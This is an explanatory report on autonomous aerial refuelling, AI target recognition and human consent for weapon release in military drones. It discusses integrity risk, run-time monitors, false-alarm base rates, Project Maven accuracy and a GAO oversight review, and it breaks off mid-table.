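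The project's best-known figure, that 60% of attempts would make contact, is therefore a forecast. The team had expected one in six, because these drones give up agility for endurance, and raised the figure in its final analysis, according to sUAS News' *Making connections at 45,000′* (2012). NASA's notice nevertheless says the project demonstrated refuelling between two unmanned aircraft. The project did test breakaways, both manual and automated, according to Shephard Media's *Autonomous aerial refuelling inches closer*, and sUAS News adds that the software triggered several well before the situation became hazardous.

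### The X-47B takes on fuel

On 22 April 2015, the Navy's X-47B, the experimental jet that had landed on a carrier in 2013, became the first unmanned aircraft to refuel in flight (NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight*). It found a crewed Boeing 707 tanker by precise satellite positioning, then used a camera to guide its probe into the tanker's refuelling basket. Aviation Week reports that the X-47B stayed connected for more than 11 minutes and received over 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg) of fuel. AIN's *X-47B Accomplishes First Unmanned Aerial Refueling Mission* (2015) reports that it also exchanged refuelling messages with a system on the tanker.

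The aircraft made five connections in all, the first a week earlier without transferring fuel. Turbulence stopped at least one other test, according to a USNI News report that the blogger spendergast (2015) reposted. The Navy has not given the total number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated. The refuelling completed the X-47B's programme, and the Navy did not develop the aircraft for service.

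### An unmanned tanker with pilots behind it

In the Navy's next step, on 4 June 2021, a human crew docked an F/A-18F with T1, Boeing's demonstrator for the MQ-25, and took on fuel. According to Seapower's *MQ-25 UAV Makes History with First Unmanned Aerial Refueling*, the crew first flew in formation with T1 to check that it was stable, and a controller on the ground then extended the hose. The crew checked the wake for about 30 seconds and made a dry contact before taking any fuel. Defense Daily reported that the two aircraft came as close as 20 feet.

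The unmanned tanker T1 transferred 300 pounds of fuel and then another 25 during ten minutes or more of contact (Navy Times' *US Navy, Boeing conduct first-ever aerial refueling with unmanned tanker*). It refuelled an E-2D radar aircraft on 18 August (ASDNews' *U.S. Navy, Boeing Score Another MQ-25 First with E-2D Refueling*, 2021) and gave an F-35C 125 kg of fuel in about ten seconds on 13 September (Host, 2021).

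These are small amounts. The fuel in June came only from the refuelling pod, because T1 had no pipes to carry fuel from its main tanks. The production MQ-25A has to deliver at least 6,350 kg at 926 km from the carrier, according to *UAV MQ-25 Mỹ đối mặt những thách thức nào* on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. The June transfers came to about 2% of that. They are good evidence that a pilot can connect safely behind an aircraft of this shape, but little evidence about refuelling several of a carrier's fighters in turn as the main tanks empty.

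### Which of this is in service

Airbus has automated the boom instead. In April 2020 it announced automatic contacts between an A310 tanker and a Portuguese F-16. Image-processing software steered the boom into the fighter's socket while an operator on the tanker watched, and the F-16's pilot held position as usual. In 2022 Spain's certification authority approved the system for daylight use on the larger A330 tanker. In 2023 an A310 took control of several small target drones in turn and guided them to about 45 metres behind it, without connecting to them.

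The certified boom is the closest of these to an operational capability, but it automates the boom operator's work, and both aircraft still carry crews. No air force or navy has publicly reported routinely refuelling unmanned aircraft or refuelling from them.

The MQ-25A may well be the first, though its testing is not finished. It passed the review for low-rate production on 19 May 2026, less than a month after its first flight. In September, the Navy ordered three aircraft from that production run, for delivery from 2029. When Boeing announced in late October that it had moved the second MQ-25A to its Illinois site for final assembly, Báo Mới's *Boeing thử nghiệm UAV MQ-25A, giải phóng tiêm kích Mỹ* credited all past fuel transfers to the T1 demonstrator and listed refuelling among the things the MQ-25A still had to confirm. The Navy is therefore buying the tanker on evidence from a demonstrator.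 That is reasonable for the aerodynamics, but the software and the fuel system are different.

### How a refuelling sortie kills people

Aerial refuelling has killed crews, although it is not a use of force. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with its KC-135 tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing all four people on the tanker and three of the seven on the bomber. In December 2018 a US Marine Corps F/A-18 collided with a KC-130J tanker during a night refuelling sortie off Japan, killing all five people on the tanker and one of the two in the fighter. Pilots were flying in both cases, so the accidents provide no evidence about software, but they show that an error close to a tanker can kill people on both aircraft.

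Collision is the worst hazard, and several lesser ones can lead to it.

| Hazard | Typical causes | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Wrong relative position, autopilot fault, unexpected turn by the tanker | Keep-out zone, independent monitor, breakaway |
| Basket strikes the receiver | Bow wave, swinging hose, overshoot after a miss | Slow closure, early miss detection, straight retreat |
| Broken hose or probe | Closing too fast, reel not taking up slack, wrong position while connected | Speed limits, reel checks, corrected holding height |
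| Fuel or debris in the engine | Leaking coupling, pieces of a broken basket ahead of the intake | Valves that close on separation, pump shut-off, leaving the area |
| Failure to disconnect | Jammed coupling, jammed reel | Steady pull to the rear, a weak point in the probe, a cutter on the hose |

Dibley and colleagues list damage from past refuelling by pilots, including cracked canopies, dented skin, and broken ports for measuring airspeed and the angle of the airflow. Broken ports matter more on an unmanned aircraft. A pilot with a broken airspeed sensor can still see the tanker and fly by eye and throttle setting. An autopilot that receives a false airspeed may change speed a few metres from the tanker, so a basket strike could lead to a collision. The autopilot's designers need a second source of airspeed and a rule for choosing between the two when the readings differ.

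The tanker's crew faces these dangers when the receiver is unmanned, and the fighter pilot faces them when the tanker is unmanned. Leaking fuel can disable an engine on the fighter, or a broken hose can hit the aircraft, and the pilot may then have to eject over the sea.

### Integrity risk

Nearly every barrier against collision depends on the aircraft accurately estimating the tanker's position. A small average error isn't enough, because an aircraft whose estimate is almost always within 10 centimetres but occasionally off by 10 metres, without warning, will eventually hit something.

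Engineers deal with this through integrity risk. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit, the system still reports its position as usable, and no effective warning comes within the time to alert. The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate, and the time to alert is the longest permitted delay before a warning. A large error with a prompt warning doesn't count, since the aircraft can break off.

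The software can't measure the error in its position estimate in flight, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the true error should exceed only with the permitted probability. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the aircraft must stop using the position estimate, even if it happens to be right.

For a civil aircraft making a basic precision approach in poor visibility, the international standard for satellite guidance allows an integrity risk of two in ten million per approach. It sets a vertical alert limit as tight as 10 metres and requires a warning within 6 seconds. A receiver closing on a basket at 0.46 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, nearly half of its final approach, so refuelling needs a much faster warning.

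Suppose we keep the same risk and apply it to the satellite system in the NASA flights, whose typical errors were 9.1 centimetres sideways and 10.7 vertically. If the errors followed a bell curve, only two in ten million would be larger than 5.2 times the typical error, so the protection levels would be

5.2 × 9.1 = 47 centimetres sideways

5.2 × 10.7 = 56 centimetres vertically.

The capture radius in those flights was 24 centimetres. A system with these errors could never guarantee a capture at that level of risk, even though its usual error is well inside the radius. It could easily guarantee that the receiver stays outside a boundary several metres from the tanker's fuselage. It is therefore sensible to require very high integrity for avoiding a collision and accept an ordinary success rate for catching the basket, since a miss followed by a clean retreat mostly means lost time.

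The calculation assumes that satellite errors follow a bell curve, but real errors have more extreme values than the curve predicts. Yan and colleagues point out that allowing for these makes the protection level larger and the system unavailable more often. The calculation also leaves out faults such as a failed satellite or an enemy's false signal.

The 50 simulated runs by Jang and colleagues, 45 of which ended in centred crossings, are almost no evidence that a system meets a requirement like this. Demonstrating a failure rate of two in ten million by testing alone would take about 15 million trials without a failure. The runs also didn't measure how often the aircraft's estimate was dangerously wrong without a warning. All five off-centre runs might have ended in safe retreats, and one of the 45 centred runs might have succeeded by luck despite a wrong estimate.

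The conformal calibration in that study can't guarantee a risk as low as two in ten million either. With 481 recorded errors, the smallest risk it can guarantee is one in 482. It would need about five million exchangeable errors to reach the lower figure.

Engineers instead reach such figures by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a dangerous navigation fault occurs on one approach in 10,000, and an independent monitor misses one such fault in 1,000. An undetected fault would then occur on one approach in ten million. A large but not impossible test programme could support the first figure with about 30,000 approaches free of such faults, and the second with about 3,000 deliberately inserted faults, all of which the monitor must catch.

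This calculation assumes that the monitor fails independently of the faults it is meant to detect. If 1% of the faults also disable the monitor, perhaps because both use the same satellite receiver, the combined risk rises to about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the risk if they were independent. Yan and colleagues warn more generally that an integrity calculation can be arithmetically correct and still have little connection to the real operation if it omits a dependence between error sources or an important kind of fault.

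### The corridor of autonomy

Even when the risk is well estimated, an official must accept it. Donald Costello, a US Navy officer, examines how that could happen in his thesis, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*. He explains that engineers now clear an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. A commanding officer then qualifies the pilot, largely by trusting that person's decisions when things go wrong. Neither process covers software that takes over the pilot's decisions. Costello, Jewell and Xu write in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* that no method existed for certifying a vehicle to make such decisions.

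Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, report an attempt to create one. In June 2021 certification specialists from the US armed services, NASA, the FAA, manufacturers and universities met online for two days and worked through one example, an unmanned receiver that finds the basket with a camera and a neural network. Both the NASA flights and the X-47B had flown under interim clearances, which come with many extra precautions and are not meant for the fleet. The group wanted a route to a permanent clearance. It agreed on the following scheme:

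1. Engineers define a keep-out zone around the tanker, and a simple monitor makes sure throughout that the receiver stays outside it.
2. Conventional software, using satellite positioning, brings the receiver to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the basket.
3. The neural network takes over the aiming, but only inside a "corridor of autonomy", a volume fixed relative to the tanker. It contains the places where the basket normally hangs and where fuel flows, plus some room for disturbances.
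4. The receiver attempts contact only if the basket is in the corridor. If the network's output would take the aircraft outside it, the monitor overrides the network.
5. After contact, satellite positioning takes over again. The receiver pushes the basket about 10 feet forward, takes its fuel and backs out the same way.

This is run-time assurance applied to refuelling. Costello and Adams treat the corridor as part of the aircraft's flight clearance, much like a maximum speed. The monitor checks the network's inputs as well as its outputs, so it can reject a plainly unusable image before the network responds to it.

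The scheme's main strength is that the hardest part of the safety proof no longer concerns the network. Officials already know how to certify a simple monitor, and if the monitor works, most of the network's errors cause only a miss. The group still wanted evidence about the network itself, adapted from European guidance on training data and learning. Costello and Adams note that civil rules, unlike MIL-STD-882E, don't let anyone accept the risk of unfinished software analysis, so a navy could clear such a system sooner than a civil regulator would.

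The corridor doesn't remove every hazard in the table. The basket can still swing into the receiver's canopy while the receiver is inside the corridor. The size of the corridor is also hard to choose, and Costello and Adams leave it to whoever builds the system. In the NASA flights, the bow wave alone pushed the basket up as much as two feet. A corridor too narrow for that would make the receiver break off constantly, but each extra foot of width lets the probe get closer to parts of the tanker it mustn't touch.

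The more serious worry is that the same satellite positioning guides the receiving aircraft in, defines the corridor and informs the monitor. If the tanker blocks the signals near the basket, the inertial sensors can guide the aircraft for some seconds, which should be long enough for it to back away in a straight line. A slowly growing false signal is harder to handle, because the position estimates used by the controller and the monitor would drift together. A separate measurement of the tanker's distance, by camera or laser, would help more here than a better network.

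The scheme is also an agreement among experts and includes no test result. Costello's later papers deal with parts of the problem. The University of Maryland's page *Donald Bucket Costello III* lists two from 2023, one on measuring distance with a neural network during refuelling and one on reusing a network's trained weights.

### Who may order a breakaway

When crewed aircraft refuel in flight, anyone aboard either one who sees a danger may call a breakaway. The receiver then drops back and down while the tanker speeds up. The crews act before asking for reasons, because a late breakaway can destroy both aircraft and an unnecessary one wastes only a few minutes. Only the tanker crew can give permission to make contact.

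An unmanned receiver can keep this asymmetry, but it can't respond to a spoken radio call, so the tanker's crew and the remote operator each need a control that sends the breakaway command over the data link. An operator working by satellite from thousands of kilometres away will often be too late, so the aircraft must also be able to break away without being told. The specialists at the 2021 meeting assumed the hardest case, with no person in or on the loop. But the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, from which they drew principles, calls for operators to be able to switch functions off.

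The NASA flights had all of these routes. The engineer could declare a miss at any moment during the approach, the pilot could disconnect the experimental software, and preset limits could disconnect it automatically. The jet returned to its normal controls within a second. The software also detected misses by itself. It then reversed the closing speed and froze its sideways and vertical commands, so the jet backed straight out instead of following a basket that might be swinging wildly. By 2007 the software moved through the phases on its own, although a year earlier it had needed the crew's consent at set points.

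The case for safety assumes that the receiver can safely back away, which is true as long as it has enough fuel to go somewhere else. Suppose a jet reaches the tanker with 400 kg more fuel than it needs to fly to the nearest runway. It burns 40 kg a minute and each attempt takes two minutes, so it has five attempts. If one attempt in three succeeds, as in the 2006 flights, the chance that all five fail is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. If nine in ten succeed, the chance is one in 100,000. The success rate therefore affects safety, because each failed attempt uses fuel. The one in 100,000 figure is too optimistic, since turbulence that spoils one attempt will probably spoil the next.

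A full breakaway uses more fuel than a miss because the receiver has to rejoin the tanker. If that takes five minutes, it uses 200 kg, half of the jet's margin. A monitor that triggers breakaways too readily can therefore use up the fuel the jet needs to make them safely. Planners should set a fuel level at which the aircraft stops trying to refuel and flies to the runway, and the software has to apply that limit before starting another attempt, not halfway through one. If no runway is within reach, as may happen far out at sea, the limit has to come much earlier, while the carrier can still take the aircraft back or send another tanker.

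Below that level, every choice is bad, and the right one depends on who is on board. An unmanned receiver that can't connect safely to a crewed tanker should break away and be lost, because only the tanker has people aboard. Engineers can write that rule in advance. When a fighter pilot is refuelling from an unmanned tanker, the same caution could kill the pilot. If the tanker's software reels in the hose because of a minor fault, the pilot may have to eject into the sea, when a slightly riskier connection would have got them home. A person who knows the pilot's fuel state should be able to overrule the software on minor faults, which requires a working link to the tanker.

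## Recognising targets from the air

Operators can tell within seconds that a docking has failed during refuelling, but they may never learn that a vehicle was mislabelled, because even the wreckage after a strike may not show what it was. Target recognition therefore relies more than refuelling does on advance testing by engineers.

### From an image to a cue

In the first step, detection, the software marks each place in an image that may contain an object of interest, usually with a box and a score, and drops every box whose score is below a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more real vehicles but also mistakes more sheds and boulders for vehicles. To grade a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand on the same images. One common rule counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the two boxes is at least half of the total area they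 cover.

Classification then assigns the object to a class, such as lorry, tank or air-defence radar, which takes a sharper image than detection. In the 1950s John Johnson, who worked for the US Army, measured how much detail people needed to succeed at such tasks half the time. He counted the pairs of light and dark lines that an observer could distinguish across an object's narrower side. Observers needed about one pair to detect an object, four to tell a lorry from a tank, and just over six to tell one model of tank from another. A digital camera needs at least two pixels per pair, so the three tasks need roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels. If each pixel covers 25 centimetres, a lorry 2.5 metres wide spans 10 pixels, so an observer would probably recognise it as a lorry but not identify the model. Trained networks have different limits from people, but they too can detect a vehicle from much farther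 away than they can identify its type.

Tracking links detections in successive frames so that a moving lorry counts as one object rather than hundreds. As with the refuelling basket, the software predicts where the lorry should be next and looks for a match near that point. If two similar lorries drive under the same trees, the software may swap their labels when they come out. An operator who had examined one lorry would then be watching the other under the first one's label.

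Fusion combines data from several sensors. A camera shows shape, an infrared sensor detects heat, radar works through cloud, and a radio receiver picks up signals from air-defence radars. The software has to work out whether a warm spot and a radio signal come from the same vehicle, which is hard when the receiver gives only a direction.

On the ground, the Pentagon does this on a far larger scale with Maven, a project it began in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes Maven as automatically detecting and identifying objects in images and video. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, the current version draws on more than 150 kinds of sensor, including satellites, drones and ground radars, and on social media posts.

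A missing signal can also mislead, because neither a missile nor an aircraft with a faulty transmitter broadcasts its identity. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists several causes that the RAF's inquiry found, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the Tornado's failure to broadcast its identity.

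The operator receives a cue, such as a box on a video or a symbol on a map, with a label and a score. According to DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, the US Army's V Corps uses Maven as a "digital spotter" that flags enemy vehicles in thousands of hours of surveillance video, saving analysts much of the viewing. A useful cue lets the operator open the source image, check how old it is and see which other classes scored nearly as high. Someone who looks only at cues can reject false alarms but has no way to notice a vehicle that the software missed.

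### A vehicle, a type of vehicle, a lawful target

An operator who sees a red box around an object on the screen may conclude that the object is a vehicle, that it is a particular type of vehicle and that it may lawfully be attacked, but these are separate claims.

Testers can measure how accurately software identifies vehicles and their types by running it on labelled images of known objects and counting its mistakes. The correct label for an image of a radar vehicle does not depend on who is standing next to the vehicle.

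There is no such label for whether an attack is lawful, which depends on who is using the object, what they are doing, what surrounds it and how much civilian harm the attack would probably cause. An attack can therefore be lawful in one case and unlawful in another, even if the images are identical. A lorry that carried ammunition in the morning may carry wounded people in the afternoon. The crew of a correctly identified radar vehicle may be trying to surrender, or a full bus may have stopped beside it, outside the frame.

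Software trained on past cases labelled by military lawyers would learn to reproduce the lawyers' decisions from images alone, even though the lawyers had also relied on intelligence reports, orders and other facts that no camera recorded. Software can still help with parts of the judgement, for example by spotting a red cross on a roof or counting the people near a vehicle. The decision itself and the legal review of the weapon belong with weapon release.

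Errors in this third claim can kill people even when the object's type is not in doubt. Lawfare describes the American strike of August 2021 in Afghanistan that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified the people it was watching. The crew had followed a white Toyota Corolla for hours and had identified the car correctly, but they were wrong about who was driving it and why. Even a perfect vehicle classifier would not have prevented the strike.

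In 2026 an apparent American strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 175 people, by Lawfare's count. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If that account is right, the decisive fact was in a record rather than an image. Some targeting experts hope software could catch such errors by checking each target against public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such software would be useful, but it would do a different job from image recognition.

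### Why most alerts can be false

Even when testers can score a claim, a system that does well in a test can do poorly in use, because real targets are usually rare. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that an aircraft's sensors pass over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. The software detects 95% of the real targets and raises a false alarm on 2% of everything else:

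true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8

Of about 29 alerts, 20 are false, or roughly two thirds. The proportion depends heavily on how many targets there are to find.

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 95% |

The software is the same in every row, but it will look much better on a test range where one object in ten is a target than in a valley where one in a thousand is.

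With 10 targets, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1% for half of the alerts to be true, and about 0.1% for nine in ten to be true. Overall accuracy does not show what share of alerts are true. The software in the example classifies 98% of the objects correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 99% correctly.

An operator can check 29 alerts quickly, so the false ones might waste little time. At the same rates, 100,000 objects would produce about 2,900 alerts, and checking them all would take much of the time the software was meant to save.

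A second sensor can remove many of the false alerts. Suppose the aircraft checks each alert with an infrared sensor that has the same 95% and 2% rates as the camera, and that the two sensors' errors are independent. On average, about 9.0 true alerts and 0.4 false ones remain, so only 4% are false, but the aircraft misses another half a target.

It is optimistic, though, to assume that the two sensors' errors are independent. A tarpaulin-covered farm vehicle with a warm engine might fool both, and people who build decoys try to achieve this. If one false alert in five passes the second check instead of one in fifty, about four remain, and their share rises back to 30%.

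The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, relies on this kind of cross-checking. Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished document, reports that the doctrine expects AI to corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms, and that it warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Agreement between sources is weaker confirmation than it seems when the sources are not independent, for example when two drones run the same recognition program or two reports draw on the same outdated database entry.

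### What happens when conditions change

The 95% and 2% in the example would change from place to place, because a network's test results apply only to objects and conditions like those in its training data. A lorry seen from the side shows its wheels and cab, but from directly above it looks like little more than a rectangle. Snow hides edges and changes how warm the ground looks compared with the vehicle.

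An enemy can deliberately cause recognition errors. Camouflage mainly lowers the detection rate, while decoys, such as an inflatable launcher with a heater inside, raise the false-alarm rate. If detection fell to 70% and false alarms rose to 6%, a system scanning 1,000 objects, 10 of them targets, would produce 7 true alerts and about 59 false ones.

Classifiers can also misidentify unfamiliar civilian objects, because many of them divide 100% of their confidence among the classes they have. If those classes are lorry, tank and radar vehicle, a drilling rig with a tall mast may score 90% for radar vehicle because it looks less like the other two. Adding an "other" class helps with the kinds of object that engineers thought to include in it.

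In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental targeting program that was tested with data from different angles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time.

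The 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers, which stayed high when its accuracy fell to 25%, though people sometimes retell it as a score from earlier tests. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, in remarks that Fudzilla (2021) reprinted. An operator who trusted the program's confidence would have expected 10 wrong labels in 100 and got 75. The 25% came from a test of an experimental program, although Military Times has since described it as accuracy in real conditions. A single test shows how badly recognition can fail after a change of sensor, but not how often it does.

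More training data would help, but the right kind may not exist. Fudzilla points out that armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery but very little of any other type, because nobody found the other types useful on the battlefield. Hidden enemy missiles are an even harder problem.

### What Project Maven has shown

Maven's early results are among the few public figures from software in military use. In December 2017, the team sent its first product to the Middle East, a program for recognising objects in video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that a week after combat trials began, the program could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

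Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

The 80% and 60% figures come from different tasks and different images, so the drop does not mean that Maven got worse. The comparison with analysts is more informative because it gives a human baseline. The result in snow fits what happened to the Air Force's program when the angle changed. But a single percentage for identifying tanks leaves out how often the software mistakes other objects for tanks, which largely determines how many alerts are false.

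The Pentagon does not seem to have published any measured accuracy for 2025 or 2026, either for Maven or for target recognition on an unmanned aircraft. The recent figures are about speed. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds. The number of targets it could process rose from about 1,000 to about 5,000 a day after the military added large language models, which are trained mainly on text.

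Five thousand targets a day is about one every 17 seconds. If 1% were wrong, there would be 50 errors a day, up from 10 at the earlier rate of 1,000 a day. This isn't an estimate of wrongful attacks, because the true error rate could be higher or lower and people review targets before a strike. But it shows why a fivefold increase in speed should come with a published error rate. Manson warns that the ability to verify and cross-check is weakening as the process speeds up.

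### Testing recognition software

A fair test of target recognition software uses conditions that were not in its training data. Video frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if engineers set aside a random fifth of their frames for testing, the software scores very well because the test frames are near copies of the training frames. Engineers should instead hold back whole groups of images, such as every image from one valley, season or sensor angle, and every image of certain individual vehicles.

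MSTAR, a public collection of 1990s radar images of military vehicles, shows how easily a test can overstate how well software recognises targets. In the usual test, a program trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees, a very small change. Published programs often score above 95%. But the collection's makers imaged each type of vehicle in its own spot, and researchers later found that a program could often identify the vehicle from the ground around it.

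Testers also need to report accuracy for each condition separately. A program that is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 30% in snow averages 91% if one test image in ten shows snow. A commander who saw only that average before using the program in winter would overestimate its accuracy in snow.

The number of tests needed therefore grows quickly. By the rule used earlier for clean records, a system must examine about 3,000 harmless objects without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is no more than 0.1%, and that result covers only one set of conditions. The objects also need to be different, because a thousand images of the same tractor count for little more than one object.

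Engineers can also test whether the software's confidence is calibrated. Among the labels to which it gives 90%, about 90% should be correct, and the Air Force's program failed this badly. But calibration on a test set can mislead when targets are rarer in use. Suppose half of the objects in the test were targets, and a score of 90% was correct nine times out of ten. Real targets were then nine times as likely as other objects to get that score. In a valley where one object in a hundred is a target, the odds are

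(1 ÷ 99) × 9 = 0.09

which means a probability of about 8%. The operator's screen would still show 90% unless somebody had corrected the score for the place.

Another safeguard is abstention, in which the software declines to label an object when its confidence is low. In another invented case, a classifier labels 100 objects and gets 80 right. If it abstains on the 30 with the lowest confidence, and 16 of its 20 errors are among them, it is right on 66 of the remaining 70, or 94%. People then have to examine the other 30. A designer can reach almost any accuracy by making the software abstain more often, so a fair report gives both the accuracy and the share of objects labelled. Abstention also depends on the errors having low confidence, so it would have done little for a program that was wrong three times out of four at 90% confidence.

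Engineers can use such tests to set operating limits for the software, much as they set speed limits for an aircraft. The limits might specify which sensors and viewing angles are acceptable and rule out use in snow. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that human control of a military AI system requires a thorough understanding of its operating boundaries. An operator who doesn't know that snow halves the software's accuracy has little reason to doubt a target cue in snowy conditions.

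Testing has to continue after the software enters service because the enemy will change its vehicles and camouflage. HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions* quotes GAO's 2022 statement that AI "needs to be continuously monitored" in case new data harm its performance. Images collected in war don't come with correct labels, but analysts can label a random sample each week. The sample has to include images in which the software flagged nothing, because checking only the alerts would never reveal a missed target. A sudden rise in alerts, or in disagreements between sensors, can also indicate a problem before the labels are ready. Engineers also have to rerun the old tests after each update, as with any retrained network.

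### GAO's review of ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report gives a rare view of how far military projects had adopted such practices. Its cases, detailed in an appendix, include automatic target recognition. According to GAO, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) also mentions a project for countering camouflage. A summary of the report in the Russian newspaper AiF, *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, mentions sensors that track enemy drones from the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle, target recognition on unmanned naval craft, and Space Force software for telling disguised weapons from orbital debris. It does not mention the CCA.

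GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department of Defense between June and August 2025 and asked each about one project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Question | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any requirements match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
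| Will anyone monitor the system's outputs continuously after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The tenets come from a 2021 memo and cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. All ten projects had taken at least one step on oversight, and nine had set up an oversight body or begun to do so.

The six offices that had identified operational risks may well be doing better than the four that hadn't, because any target-recognition program carries such risks. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which could also explain some of the gaps. She added that the tenets are in a memo, not a binding instruction, according to KJZZ's copy of the article. GAO cautions that ten cases can't show how common these answers are across the department.

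The three "don't know" answers are worrying even for early projects, because engineers need to plan for continuous monitoring in the design. The system has to store its images and scores, and somebody has to pay analysts to label them. EconoTimes and KJZZ give only totals, so it is unclear whether any of the three projects recognises targets. The survey also asked officials about their procedures, and a project with every procedure in place could still have a high false-alarm rate.

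GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a charter for the council that discusses responsible AI, which had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. It also recommended addressing staffing in the division in charge, which had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, though officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Neither recommendation requires a project to measure its false-alarm rate or publish the result.

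## Choosing a target and releasing a weapon

Once a radar vehicle has been correctly identified, a person or a program still has to select it as a target, match a weapon to it and release the weapon. American forces divide the whole process into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An engagement runs from selecting a particular target to releasing a weapon at it, which covers the target step and the first part of the engage step.

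### Six steps to an attack

In the earlier example of the strike on the air-defence site, a CCA flying ahead of a crewed fighter finds a possible target when its receiver picks up a radar signal. To fix the target, it has to work out exactly where the signal comes from and what is sending it. A receiver that measures direction to within one degree can be 500 metres out at a range of 30 kilometres, so the aircraft needs a second bearing from another position, or a camera image. The CCA then tracks the vehicle in case it drives off.

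At the target step, planners decide what the attack should achieve, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people nearby, check the location against a list of protected sites and get approval from someone authorised to give it. The engage step covers the order to fire, the release and the weapon's flight. At the assess step, people and software work out what the weapon hit and whether to attack again. When a person chooses each target, the work typically divides as follows.

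| Step | What software may do | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search sensor data and flag objects | Where to search, and for what |
| Fix | Calculate the position and suggest a class | That the object is hostile |
| Track | Follow the object and predict its path | Usually nothing |
| Target | Propose weapons, estimate blast damage, check lists of protected sites | An attack on this object with this weapon |
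| Engage | Fly to a firing position, release and guide the weapon | The release |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Whether to attack again |

A commander can also give approval much earlier, before the find step. For example, the commander can order an attack on any air-defence radar in a certain valley before noon, and the software applies that order to whatever it identifies as one. The recognition program can stay the same, but nobody has looked at the particular vehicle before the weapon is released.

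Approval to strike a moving target can also go out of date. A lorry driving at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds, which may take it from open ground into a village.

### Agents that have to ask

Maj. Trent McMullen's test squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida flies two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). His team requires its software agents to request permission before they take a simulated shot, Aerospace America reports from a 2026 aerospace conference. This applies even to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and error. The team began with navigation and safety checks, moved on to intercepting a single opponent beyond visual range, and most recently flew two XQ-58s with an F-15E and an F-16.

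Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command described the same division of work in operations. Software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators confirm that the target is hostile and authorise the release.

A rule requiring operator consent can be enforced by conventional software that sits between the agent and the weapon and passes on a command to fire only if an operator has consented. Engineers can verify this software even when they can't verify the agent, much as with run-time assurance. Consent should apply to a single track, expire after a short time and lapse if the software loses the object. Otherwise, if two lorries' labels are swapped while the lorries are under trees, the weapon could be fired at the one the operator didn't approve.

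The gate guarantees that somebody consented, but not that the person had time to think or anything to check, which is a problem for supervision. McMullen also wants to question agents after a mission about why they acted, as instructors question pilots. Neural networks don't provide reliable explanations of their actions, so a log of what the agent's sensors recorded and when it requested permission to fire may be the realistic substitute.

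### What three missile shots tested

Since late 2025, unmanned jets from Turkey, Australia and the United States have each fired an air-to-air missile in a test. Baykar builds the Turkish jet, the Kızılelma, and Boeing builds the Australian one, the MQ-28.

| Aircraft | Target | What the automation did | Who consented |
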